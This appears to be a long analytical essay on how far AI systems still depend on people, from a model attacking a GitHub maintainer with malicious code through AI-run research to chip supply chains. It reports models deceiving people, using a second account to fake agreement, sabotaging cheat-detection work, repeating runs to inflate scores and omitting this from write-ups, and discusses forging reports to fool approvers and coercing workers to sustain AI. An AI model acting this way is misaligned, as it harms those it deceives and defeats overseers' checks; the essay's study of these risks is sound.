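Bot Mutiny reports a different result when replays started earlier. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, but in 13% when Anthropic edited the model's previous reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that this was due to a kind of "momentum".

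The two sets of results are fairly consistent. A doubt in the model's own reasoning before it committed itself made a large difference, while later facts made very little. A maintainer could not have relied on ending the attack by writing back to insist that he was a real person.

The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that he was an AI, although people who use such assistants have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found no equally bad arguments from the model that he was real. They suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue its task, but they lack the information about its training needed to confirm this.

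They then tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges to see whether the problem was limited to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for the other four. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fake, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do to real people. The newest Anthropic models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment and may have behaved well because of it, so their figures may be too low.

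When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly gave practical reasons. In one run it couldn't send email or get past GitHub's CAPTCHA, so it never reached anyone it could deceive. Sign-up checks still give people some protection, though a determined agent can sometimes defeat them.

### Work for an unseen employer

Paying someone is simpler than deceiving them, and the agent may not have to explain what the job is for. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people for physical tasks such as collecting parcels, attending meetings and taking photographs. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and an agent can search the listings and book someone through its own software. The agent could pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable such a wallet the way a bank can freeze an account.

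Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, but that shows only that they wanted work. When the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his services in the site's first weeks, he earned nothing. The jobs he found were mostly publicity for AI start-ups, and many appeared to be posted by people rather than agents. The site therefore provides only weak evidence of demand from agents, though it was very new, and an agent can also hire people through ordinary freelance sites, as GPT-4 did with help.

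There is much better evidence that people will work for an employer they have never met, even when the work is plainly criminal. In March 2024 a group of men burned down a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who organised the attack, had taken instructions from Russia's Wagner Group over Telegram, and he and the others expected payment. A capable AI agent could send the same messages. Earl and several of the others went to prison, but the method is much less risky for whoever gives the orders than for the people who carry them out.

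Few jobs for a misaligned AI would look as obviously criminal as arson. One person could receive a box of computer parts and another could install them in a rented room, and neither would have much reason to ask questions. They would be ordinary suppliers, or unwitting accomplices if the AI had to lie about who it was. Splitting up the work like this makes refusal less likely because nobody sees enough of the plan to object to it.

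### Attachment and belief

Some people have already acted on a chatbot's behalf without being paid. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was a person. He told WIRED that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home to talk to it. He also published conversations with the model, and Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. LaMDA was far weaker than current models and had no plan to recruit anyone, but Lemoine became loyal to it even though he was supposed to be testing it.

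Attachment can also spread to much larger groups. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some described losing it as losing a friend. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a forum post from the following month, Adele Lopez collected cases of people who had adopted a chatbot's persona as a companion or cause. They posted manifestos it had written and shared prompts meant to produce the same persona in other models. These people were helping a pattern of AI behaviour spread, and many of them knew it. However, posting online and complaining to a company are legal and take little effort. I know of no documented case in which someone stole a model's weights out of loyalty to it.

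Controlled experiments give a better idea of how much AI can influence an average person, though they mostly measure opinions. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had people talk to chatbots that argued for an election candidate. In the United States, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about four points on a 100-point scale. Effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were around ten points. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that extra training for persuasion could make a model up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

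Another experiment came closer to measuring what people do. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who could earn a bonus for succeeding, argued for a particular answer. About 68% of the time, people gave the answer that Claude argued for, compared with 60% for the human persuaders. Claude also did better than the humans when arguing for wrong answers, which cost people money.

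None of these experiments asked anyone to break the law or risk their job, which is much more to ask than a small change of opinion about a candidate. But an agent looking for an accomplice can approach many people and needs to persuade only the most receptive.

### Any one of 500, or all of five

Suppose that 500 people have the access an agent needs, that any one of them will do, and that each would agree with a probability of 1%. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is

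1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

Now suppose that five people must all approve an action, and that the agent can deceive each of them with a probability of 20%. The chance that it deceives all five is

0.2^5 ≈ 0.03%,

or about once in 3,000 attempts. The five approvers are twenty times as easy to win over as the 500 employees, yet the company is far safer with them. When one person is enough, the least loyal or most gullible employee decides the outcome. When everyone has to agree, it is the most careful one.

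The 1% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.1%, the chance of finding someone among the 500 falls to 39%. Cutting the number of people with access from 500 to five has a larger effect, lowering the chance to about 5% even if the rate stays at 1%.

The first calculation also assumes that the agent can ask all 500 people without consequences. Suppose instead that it approaches them one at a time, and 1% agree, 5% report it and the rest quietly refuse. Reports are five times as common as acceptances, so the agent has only about a one in six chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. Making it easy to report a strange request may therefore help more than trying to make every employee incorruptible. But someone has to be able to act on the report. The developer who exposed Mythos 5's code could warn the maintainers but could not switch off the agent. Only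 AISI could have done that, and the agent reached its output limit before anyone stopped it.

### When the approvers see the same forgery

The 0.03% depends on the five approvers making mistakes independently, and in many organisations they would not. An agent that wants a company to install a program might send all five the same forged safety report. If one such forgery in five would fool anyone who reads it, and the rest would fool nobody, each approver still has a 20% chance of being wrong, but they are all wrong at the same time. The chance that the agent deceives all five is then 20%, 625 times as high as before, and the last four signatures add no protection.

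Most real cases would fall between these extremes. Suppose that one forgery in ten is excellent and fools each approver 90% of the time, while the rest fool each approver about 12% of the time. Each approver is still wrong about 20% of the time overall, and the chance that all five are wrong is about 6%. Nearly all of this risk comes from the excellent forgeries, so a sixth approver reading the same report would reduce it only slightly.

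Approvers can also mislead each other. The fifth person to sign may see four signatures and assume that somebody checked. Mythos 5 tried to exploit this tendency by using a second account to make one agent's opinion look like two people's. If approvers all ask the same AI assistant to summarise a document, one set of hidden instructions could corrupt every summary.

A company that wants five approvals to give more protection than one should therefore give the approvers different evidence. One might run the program on an isolated machine, while another calls the supposed author on a number the company already had. A third could ask the owner of the affected system whether anyone had requested the change. Each approver should record a decision before seeing the others', and any of them should be able to stop the action. Something like this happened by accident on GitHub, where the maintainer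 examined the proposed change and the outside developer tested a different file, so Mythos 5 would have needed two convincing forgeries to deceive them both.

Separate checks take time, and people who have to make dozens of them a day will start to skip them. The checks make most sense for a few actions that would be hard to undo, such as copying a model's weights or giving an agent control of a payment account. Even then, a company has to notice failed attempts. If each attempt had a 0.03% chance of success, an agent that could try a thousand times without raising suspicion would have about a 27% chance of getting through.

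## Whether goals and training still depend on people

People can refuse to help an agent, and they may also be able to change the goals it needs help with. They design the training that produces those goals, and they decide when to train the model's successor. As long as they control both, a developer that discovers a misaligned AI can correct the fault in the next version.

### Written goals and learned tendencies

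An operator sets a goal by writing an instruction. The shopkeeper told her agent to keep the number of open complaints low, and she could reread that instruction and change it in a minute. But she never mentioned deleting complaints. The agent may have acquired its readiness to delete them in training, as a tendency that nobody wrote down and she couldn't look up.

Training can produce such tendencies because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, including behaviour the developer didn't intend. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pre-trained model some ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. In some cases, a program could pass the test without doing the task, for instance by quitting early in a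 way that counted as success.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways no task had rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals while giving reassuring answers, and it cooperated with fictional criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

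The researchers had made cheating likely by teaching the model how to do it and choosing tasks with known weaknesses, but they had not asked for sabotage or rewarded it. Ordinary safety training afterwards made the model behave well in conversation, though it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks helped more. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, presumably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with doing wrong.

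Models that companies sell also cheat. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of its prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may reflect the prompts as well as Sol's tendencies.

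People designed the training in MacDiarmid's experiment, so they could examine what had happened, change an instruction and train the model again. That is an advantage, but it does not guarantee that anyone chose the model's tendencies or would have noticed them without looking.

Goals also persist without further human work, unlike electricity, which power station staff have to keep supplying and can therefore cut off. Once training has put a tendency into the weights, people have to retrain the model or stop using it to get rid of that tendency, and they first need to know that something is wrong.

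### Who builds the next model

People have a chance to correct such a fault in the next training run, if they still understand and direct the work. Companies don't fully disclose who does what, and their practices differ, so the table below is only a rough picture of a leading company in late 2026.

| Step | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and budget | Drafts plans and forecasts | Decide what to build and assign the money and chips |
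| Research on training methods | Writes and runs many of the experiments | Choose most of the directions and judge the results |
| Training software | Writes most of the code | Request changes and review them |
| Data and practice tasks | Generates and filters a growing share | Choose sources, buy data and hire experts |
| Pre-training | Helps to watch for faults | Start the run and decide whether to continue |
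| Post-training | Supplies examples and rates answers | Decide which behaviour to reward, and write and rate some answers |
| Testing and release | Runs and scores many of the tests | Interpret the results and decide whether to release the model |

Epoch AI, a research group, divides the work more finely, into over sixty tasks, and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Rating tasks separately is useful because a company could automate most of them and still need people to train a model.

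### What the 2026 figures measure

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The State of AI explains that a similar figure for May, over 80%, counted code that Anthropic had merged into its working software. The share had been in the low single digits before early 2025. These figures measure who wrote the code, but not who decided what it should do. By this measure, an engineer who asks Claude for a program, rejects two attempts and accepts the third has written none of the code.

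Claude leads a much smaller share of the research. Anthropic estimates that it led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a general request while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from records of its work in July and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the results on Epoch's scale. AI at least collaborated with people on over 90% of the work, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

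Since Claude was grading Claude, the estimate would be more convincing if people had regraded a sample. Even if the estimate is accurate, the other 74% could include most of the decisions that determine whether a new model works.

METR looked at the results of the research instead. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. In November, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building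 AI* that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, since it might help competitors.

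A doubling of progress implies that AI multiplies researchers' labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a rough estimate of how much. She works at METR, but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. A model's capability depends on the compute used to train it and on the efficiency of the training methods. If compute grows at its usual rate, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that these are about equally important, so that

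rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

Cotra assumes that, with the same experiment compute, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises her estimate for a doubling to about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about twelve. Cotra's estimate depends heavily on her assumption about labour and compute, and on progress being twice as fast. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI is adding much less labour.

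### Leaving AI to do the research

An AI that multiplies researchers' labour by ten may still be unable to do research without them. In October 2026, Owen and Bye reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* on an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method by themselves. The researchers gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked for a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

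Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Under a more generous assessment Sol achieved 35%, but its method slowed training down, and some of its improvement came from repeating nearly identical runs until one scored well by chance. Both models repeated runs this way, and their records show they knew it would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the repeat runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

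Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the human paper in their training data but still didn't match its result. Astra came closest by partly reconstructing the published method without acknowledging it. The models therefore seem to have struggled to carry out a good idea as well as to find one.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on less clearly defined questions. It gave them the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both results.

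The agents proposed some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but they dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, based on poor or artificial data. They finished hours early and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models. Their own AI reviews identified many of the problems the human reviewers later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Several members of the team, including Kapoor and Narayanan, were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself explosively. They acknowledge this and recruited some colleagues who disagreed with them. Epoch's test is also limited because it used only one research problem, and AI companies have stronger internal models and can give them far more computing power. Still, in November,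 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real work tasks.

These results are compatible with METR's finding. METR measured the progress of people and AI working together, mainly with benchmarks that have clear answers, whereas the two tests had AI work on a research problem without people. Kapoor and his colleagues accept that AI can greatly speed up work that is easy to check, such as making existing systems more efficient.

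The agents' judgement may also be improving quickly. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing one good step is easier than noticing that a week's work has gone in the wrong direction, but an agent with better judgement should make fewer of the mistakes that ruined the agents' papers.

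### If the technical staff left

Cotra has proposed a more direct measure of how much AI research depends on people. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she asks how much technical progress would slow if the leading AI company dismissed all its technical staff. She counts AI research as fully automated if progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, though she calls the exact threshold arbitrary. A year's progress would then take less than 16 months without the staff.

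Cotra also names other milestones. AI reaches *adequacy* when it can make any progress without people, however slowly, and *parity* when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, progress would speed up if the people left, because they only get in the way.

Removing people can stop all output even when AI does most of the work. Cotra compares this to farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery but by 100% without farmers, because tractors don't run farms by themselves. Similarly, suppose a research project used to take people 100 days. AI now does 90 days' worth of the work a hundred times as fast, and people still need ten days for the rest, so the project takes about 11 days. If AI can't do the remaining part at all, the project never finishes without people.

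When Cotra proposed the measure, she thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. If agents had to replace all the human researchers, she expected them to get badly stuck and stop making progress within weeks, though she would not have been shocked to learn that AI could already make some progress alone. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. After METR's November report, she thought a simple extrapolation pointed to much faster progress than most outside researchers had predicted.

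A company could test how much its research still depends on people without dismissing its researchers. It could give agents a copy of a research project and a fixed share of the company's chips, leave them alone for a month, and compare their progress with the usual team's. The test would use the company's real work and last longer than the six days in the July study.

Cotra's measure also indicates how much power the staff have. If research would stop without them, engineers who think a new model is dangerous can block it by refusing to work. If research would slow by only 25%, a mass resignation would add at most four months to a year's work, and the company might accept the delay. The models already in use would keep running in either case.

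### Approving a training run

Even if AI did all the research, people could still decide whether a large training run went ahead. Pre-training a leading model needs a huge cluster of chips, and an AI would struggle to find a substitute. A company's managers choose which project gets a cluster, and they can stop a run before it finishes. Governments could also set legal limits on such runs.

It is harder for the managers to see what they are approving. They know how many chips a run uses, but they have to rely on reports of smaller experiments and safety tests to judge what the new model will be like. As AI does more of the research, it is also likely to write more of these reports. In Epoch's test, anyone who read only Sol's and Fable 5's write-ups could have concluded that both models had found a useful new method. Epoch's researchers found out otherwise only by checking the underlying runs,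 and an AI company has far more runs to check. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that companies also have a strong incentive to take people out of this work, because the first to automate it could gain a decisive advantage.

One approval can also cover many smaller decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which people used its coding agent. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The sessions were not training runs, but if researchers divide their work with AI in the same way, they let it decide many of the details that shape the next model.

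In MacDiarmid's experiment, a short instruction about cheating greatly affected how far the misbehaviour spread. A manager approving the budget would have seen the same request for chips with or without that instruction.

Little is publicly known about whether a model could use such details to influence its successor. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pick up another's traits by training on its output, even when the output seems unrelated to those traits. This happened mainly when both models started from the same weights, and the first model didn't have to plan it. MacDiarmid's experiment showed that a model may also interfere with work meant to detect its faults. Neither result shows that a model could deliberately shape its successor in a company's real training and get past the company's checks. The closest public case may be one reported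 by Reuters, in which an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that if AI systems build their own successors, occasional faults could accumulate, becoming more common and harder to explain until people could no longer control the systems. EleutherAI's model of AI labour describes a similar process.

Managers would understand more of what they approve if some of the evidence came from people and tools that the current model had not influenced. For example, before giving the new model a cluster, they could have a separate team repeat a few important experiments from the original data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.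 That would help if the company couldn't restrict what they looked at. During METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

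## How many people it takes to keep AI running

An AI that could train its successor without help would still need somebody to replace a broken cooling pump. The pump comes from a factory that other people run, and the factory needs steel, electricity and lorry drivers. If robots are slow to take over this work, AI's need for these workers could protect people for longer than its need for human researchers does, provided the workers can use their leverage.

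### From the power station to the mine

Suppose that everyone who works for a large data centre or its suppliers stopped working at once, and no robots replaced them. Nobody has tried this, so the estimates below are rough.

| Link | What people do | How long it could run unattended | When its loss would affect the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Balance supply and demand, deliver fuel, repair lines | Hours to days | At once, except for backup power |
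| Backup generators | Deliver diesel, fix engines | One to a few days | At once |
| Cooling | Treat water, replace pumps and filters | Weeks to months | Within minutes |
| Servers | Replace failed parts | Months to years | Gradually |
| Chip factories | Service machines, deliver gases and chemicals | Hours to days | After a few years |
| Mines and transport | Drive and repair vehicles, run machinery | Hours | After months or years, as stocks run out |

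The grid would probably fail first, because it depends on operators to correct imbalances before they spread and on crews to refuel power stations and repair lines. Vasquez reported in *‘Abnormal system.’ Grid operators brace for the worst* (2020) that the body overseeing the security of the North American grid warned in April 2020 that the pandemic might leave too few employees to direct the flow of electricity safely. Around then, New York's grid operator had about three dozen staff live at its control centres to keep them from catching the virus. That is a small group for a state of about 20 million people, but US electricity companies employ roughly 400,000 people in all. Solar panels and batteries need much less attention than gas or coal plants, so a data centre with its own solar farm might outlast the grid by a long time.

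Servers fail more gradually. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, and the supplier had to repair many of those failures. If every failure permanently disabled a machine, half would be out of use after about 34 months at the lower rate and 14 months at the higher one. But restarting the software sometimes fixes the problem. According to *Leto* (2026), it resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and a separate study of 256 GPUs put the share at 73%.

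In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of more than 800 ordinary servers off Orkney and left it there for two years. The servers failed about an eighth as often as similar ones on land, perhaps because the container held dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to knock anything loose. People still supplied the electricity, and AI servers run much hotter than these did.

Training is more fragile than running a finished model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) repeats an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, and one failure can interrupt the whole training job. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 2,000 AI chips where each month's longest uninterrupted run lasted 24 to 80 hours, and broken machines mostly had to wait for outside technicians. Copies of a finished model run separately, so a broken server stops only the copies on it. An AI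 that had lost its repair staff could stop training and keep running with a shrinking number of copies.

Chip factories need far more people than data centres. The US Commerce Department said in 2024 that three factories planned in Arizona by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, would employ about 6,000 people, or 2,000 each. A large data centre in Texas was expected to need only about 100 permanent staff. Restarting a chip factory is hard even when all its employees are available. A winter storm cut the power to Samsung's factory in Austin in February 2021, and production took about six weeks to recover. Building a replacement would take years and, according to Fortune (2026), could cost tens of billions of dollars.

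Further back, the supply chain spreads around the world. GLOBAÏA has mapped 394 places in it, including 161 chip factories, a cobalt belt in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and the town of Spruce Pine in North Carolina, which supplies most of the very pure quartz that chip makers use. Hurricane Helene closed the Spruce Pine mines for about two weeks in 2024, but chip makers had quartz in stock.

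### Two forecasts of AI without people

If machines did all this work, AI would no longer need people. In January 2026, Cotra proposed defining *self-sufficient AI* as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To meet this definition, AIs would have to do more than keep the existing machines running. They could at first fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make chips and build power stations. They would also have to be operating the equipment already, so an AI that could run every power station isn't self-sufficient if people still run them. Cotra expects AIs to be given this work soon after they can do it, because AI companies and chip makers would rush to automate.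 She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. An AI would have to be self-sufficient to keep running indefinitely after killing everyone, but it might take control much sooner. She considers it plausible that AI systems could run the world securely while people still did important physical jobs for them.

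Timothy B. Lee, who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots, expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer. He and Cotra compared their forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, and he saw a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

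### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra suspects that the robots' AI limits them more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. Lee points to the difficulty of matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) calls separating two pieces of fabric a demanding test, because too much force distorts the fabric and too little fails to grip it.

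Lee is also worried about repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need fixing after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. This seems a stronger objection than the one about hands. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. But a robot that breaks every week needs a repair crew however good its hands are, and if the crew is human, the AI still depends on people.

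Chip factories rely on knowledge that isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. He thinks so because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra replied that companies could train AI on this knowledge while the workers are still there, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, added that companies trying to build factories in the United States can't find enough trained staff. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* describes that shortage. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that most routine factory tasks were already automated and that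 people were there mainly to fix things.

Cotra's reply works only if AI systems take over the technicians' jobs before the technicians are gone. After AI systems have done those jobs for years, losing the technicians would matter little. Lee's estimate of decades looks more plausible if the systems have only read the manuals, though an AI that works much faster than people might need less time. A lot therefore depends on whether the technicians or their employers let AI record what the technicians know.

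Lee and Cotra also expect automation to take different forms. Lee thinks machines that do one job, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor, will usually be cheaper than humanoids. A person would bring the parts, unload the driverless lorry or repair the arm. Such machines could do 95–99% of the work and still leave people indispensable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing.

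An AI much cleverer than people might not need humanoid robots at all. Cotra imagines one directing laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, as in Yudkowsky's protein scenario. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some alternative, but thinks it could take decades. Robot statistics are evidence only about the ordinary industrial route, and electronics are a formidable obstacle even on that route. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has summarised a plan for robots to build up an industry on the Moon over "just a few decades". The plan involves six generations of machinery, and the robots make all their own electronics only in the last one.

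### What robots were doing in 2026

Factories were using about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed over 600,000 that year, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. Chinese electrical and electronics companies alone installed 96,400 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Most industrial robots repeat a few movements in one place. Their numbers are growing steadily, which is far from the sudden change that Cotra's forecast requires.

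Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a low base. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports that IDC, a market research company, counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. The average price fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted about 22,000 shipments for the same period, and HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* gives Counterpoint's total for the first nine months as more than 38,000. A Chinese industry report covered in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) claims that China alone shipped over 40,000 in six months.

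Few of these robots replace workers in the AI supply chain. By IDC's count, about 69% went to places like laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that over 70% were for industrial or commercial use. The two sources may classify the same robots differently, since a humanoid that greets visitors at a shop is in commercial use. HumanoidMegaHub attributes most of the third-quarter growth to theme parks, shops and other public venues.

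Humanoid robots are improving, though. The American company Figure says its humanoids completed 56% of trials of household tasks, such as making beds, in 30 homes they had not seen before (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. The difference suggests that better training can make existing robots much more capable, which supports Cotra's view. But a 56% success rate would be too low for the repairs that keep a chip factory open.

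The growth rate matters more than the current numbers. Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 in 2026. IDC forecast over 510,000 for 2030 in an April 2026 article and has since raised this to over 750,000, which is close to doubling every year from 50,000. If output kept doubling, the total number of humanoids ever made would be

- about 1.5 million by the end of 2030,
- about 100 million by the end of 2036,
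- more than a billion by the end of 2040.

This arithmetic is consistent with Lee's view that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. He and Cotra disagree about whether the good prototype exists yet. Ten more years of doubling would also be extraordinary, because factories would have to make about 51 million humanoids in 2036 alone, more than half the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year. Shipment figures also don't show how often a robot breaks, which is what Lee most wants to know.

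### From tens of millions to a few hundred

Self-sufficiency is an extreme condition, and people could lose most of their protection long before AI meets it. Cotra therefore suggests tracking how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs. She guesses that the current population needs tens of millions of people. Lee agrees, though neither has calculated the number.

Cotra thinks it matters a lot whether keeping AI running takes a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it takes only thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with people who had joined it willingly or whom it could coerce. A group that small could be housed in one place, watched constantly and paid well.

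People have coerced essential workers in this way. Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022, and its Ukrainian staff kept generating electricity under armed guard for about six months. Some stayed partly because abandoning the plant could have caused a disaster. The soldiers could threaten the staff because they all worked at one site. Nobody could post guards over tens of millions of people in dozens of countries without already controlling much of the world.

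Lee doubts that thousands of people could ever be enough to keep AI running. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and deal with unexpected problems at a particular mine in Chile. A robot might do 99% of each job, but a person has to be nearby to do the rest.

Some arithmetic supports him. If 30 million people sustain AI today and machines take over 99% of the work, 300,000 people remain. To get down to 1,000, machines would have to do about 99.997%. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees, so a single post at each of the 394 mapped sites would need nearly 2,000 people, not counting anyone at the power stations, ports and roads in between.

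However, an AI might not need to sustain the whole present supply chain. It could abandon most of the data centres, use up stocks, and keep a few factories that make simpler chips. A smaller AI population would need fewer people, though not proportionately fewer, because even one chip factory requires chemicals, spare parts and power. The AI could also delay growth, which may require tens of millions of workers, while a few thousand people might keep some servers and solar panels working for a decade.

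The number of people needed also doesn't measure how easily the AI could replace them. Cotra describes workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks a society run this way might be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he believes it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. If anyone else could do the job, a worker following instructions through an earpiece couldn't bargain by threatening to leave, the way a chip engineer with 20 years' experience can.

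### Why so many workers have so little say

Hardly any of the tens of millions of people who keep AI running know which AI they are serving, so they are a weaker check on it than a workforce of that size might seem. A copper miner can't tell whether the metal will end up in a hospital scanner or in a server that runs a misaligned AI. Grid operators don't know which AI a data centre is running either, and cutting off its power might also take a hospital's records offline. In the terms used for choke points, the supply is hard to replace but fails the test of visibility, and withholding it can harm other users.

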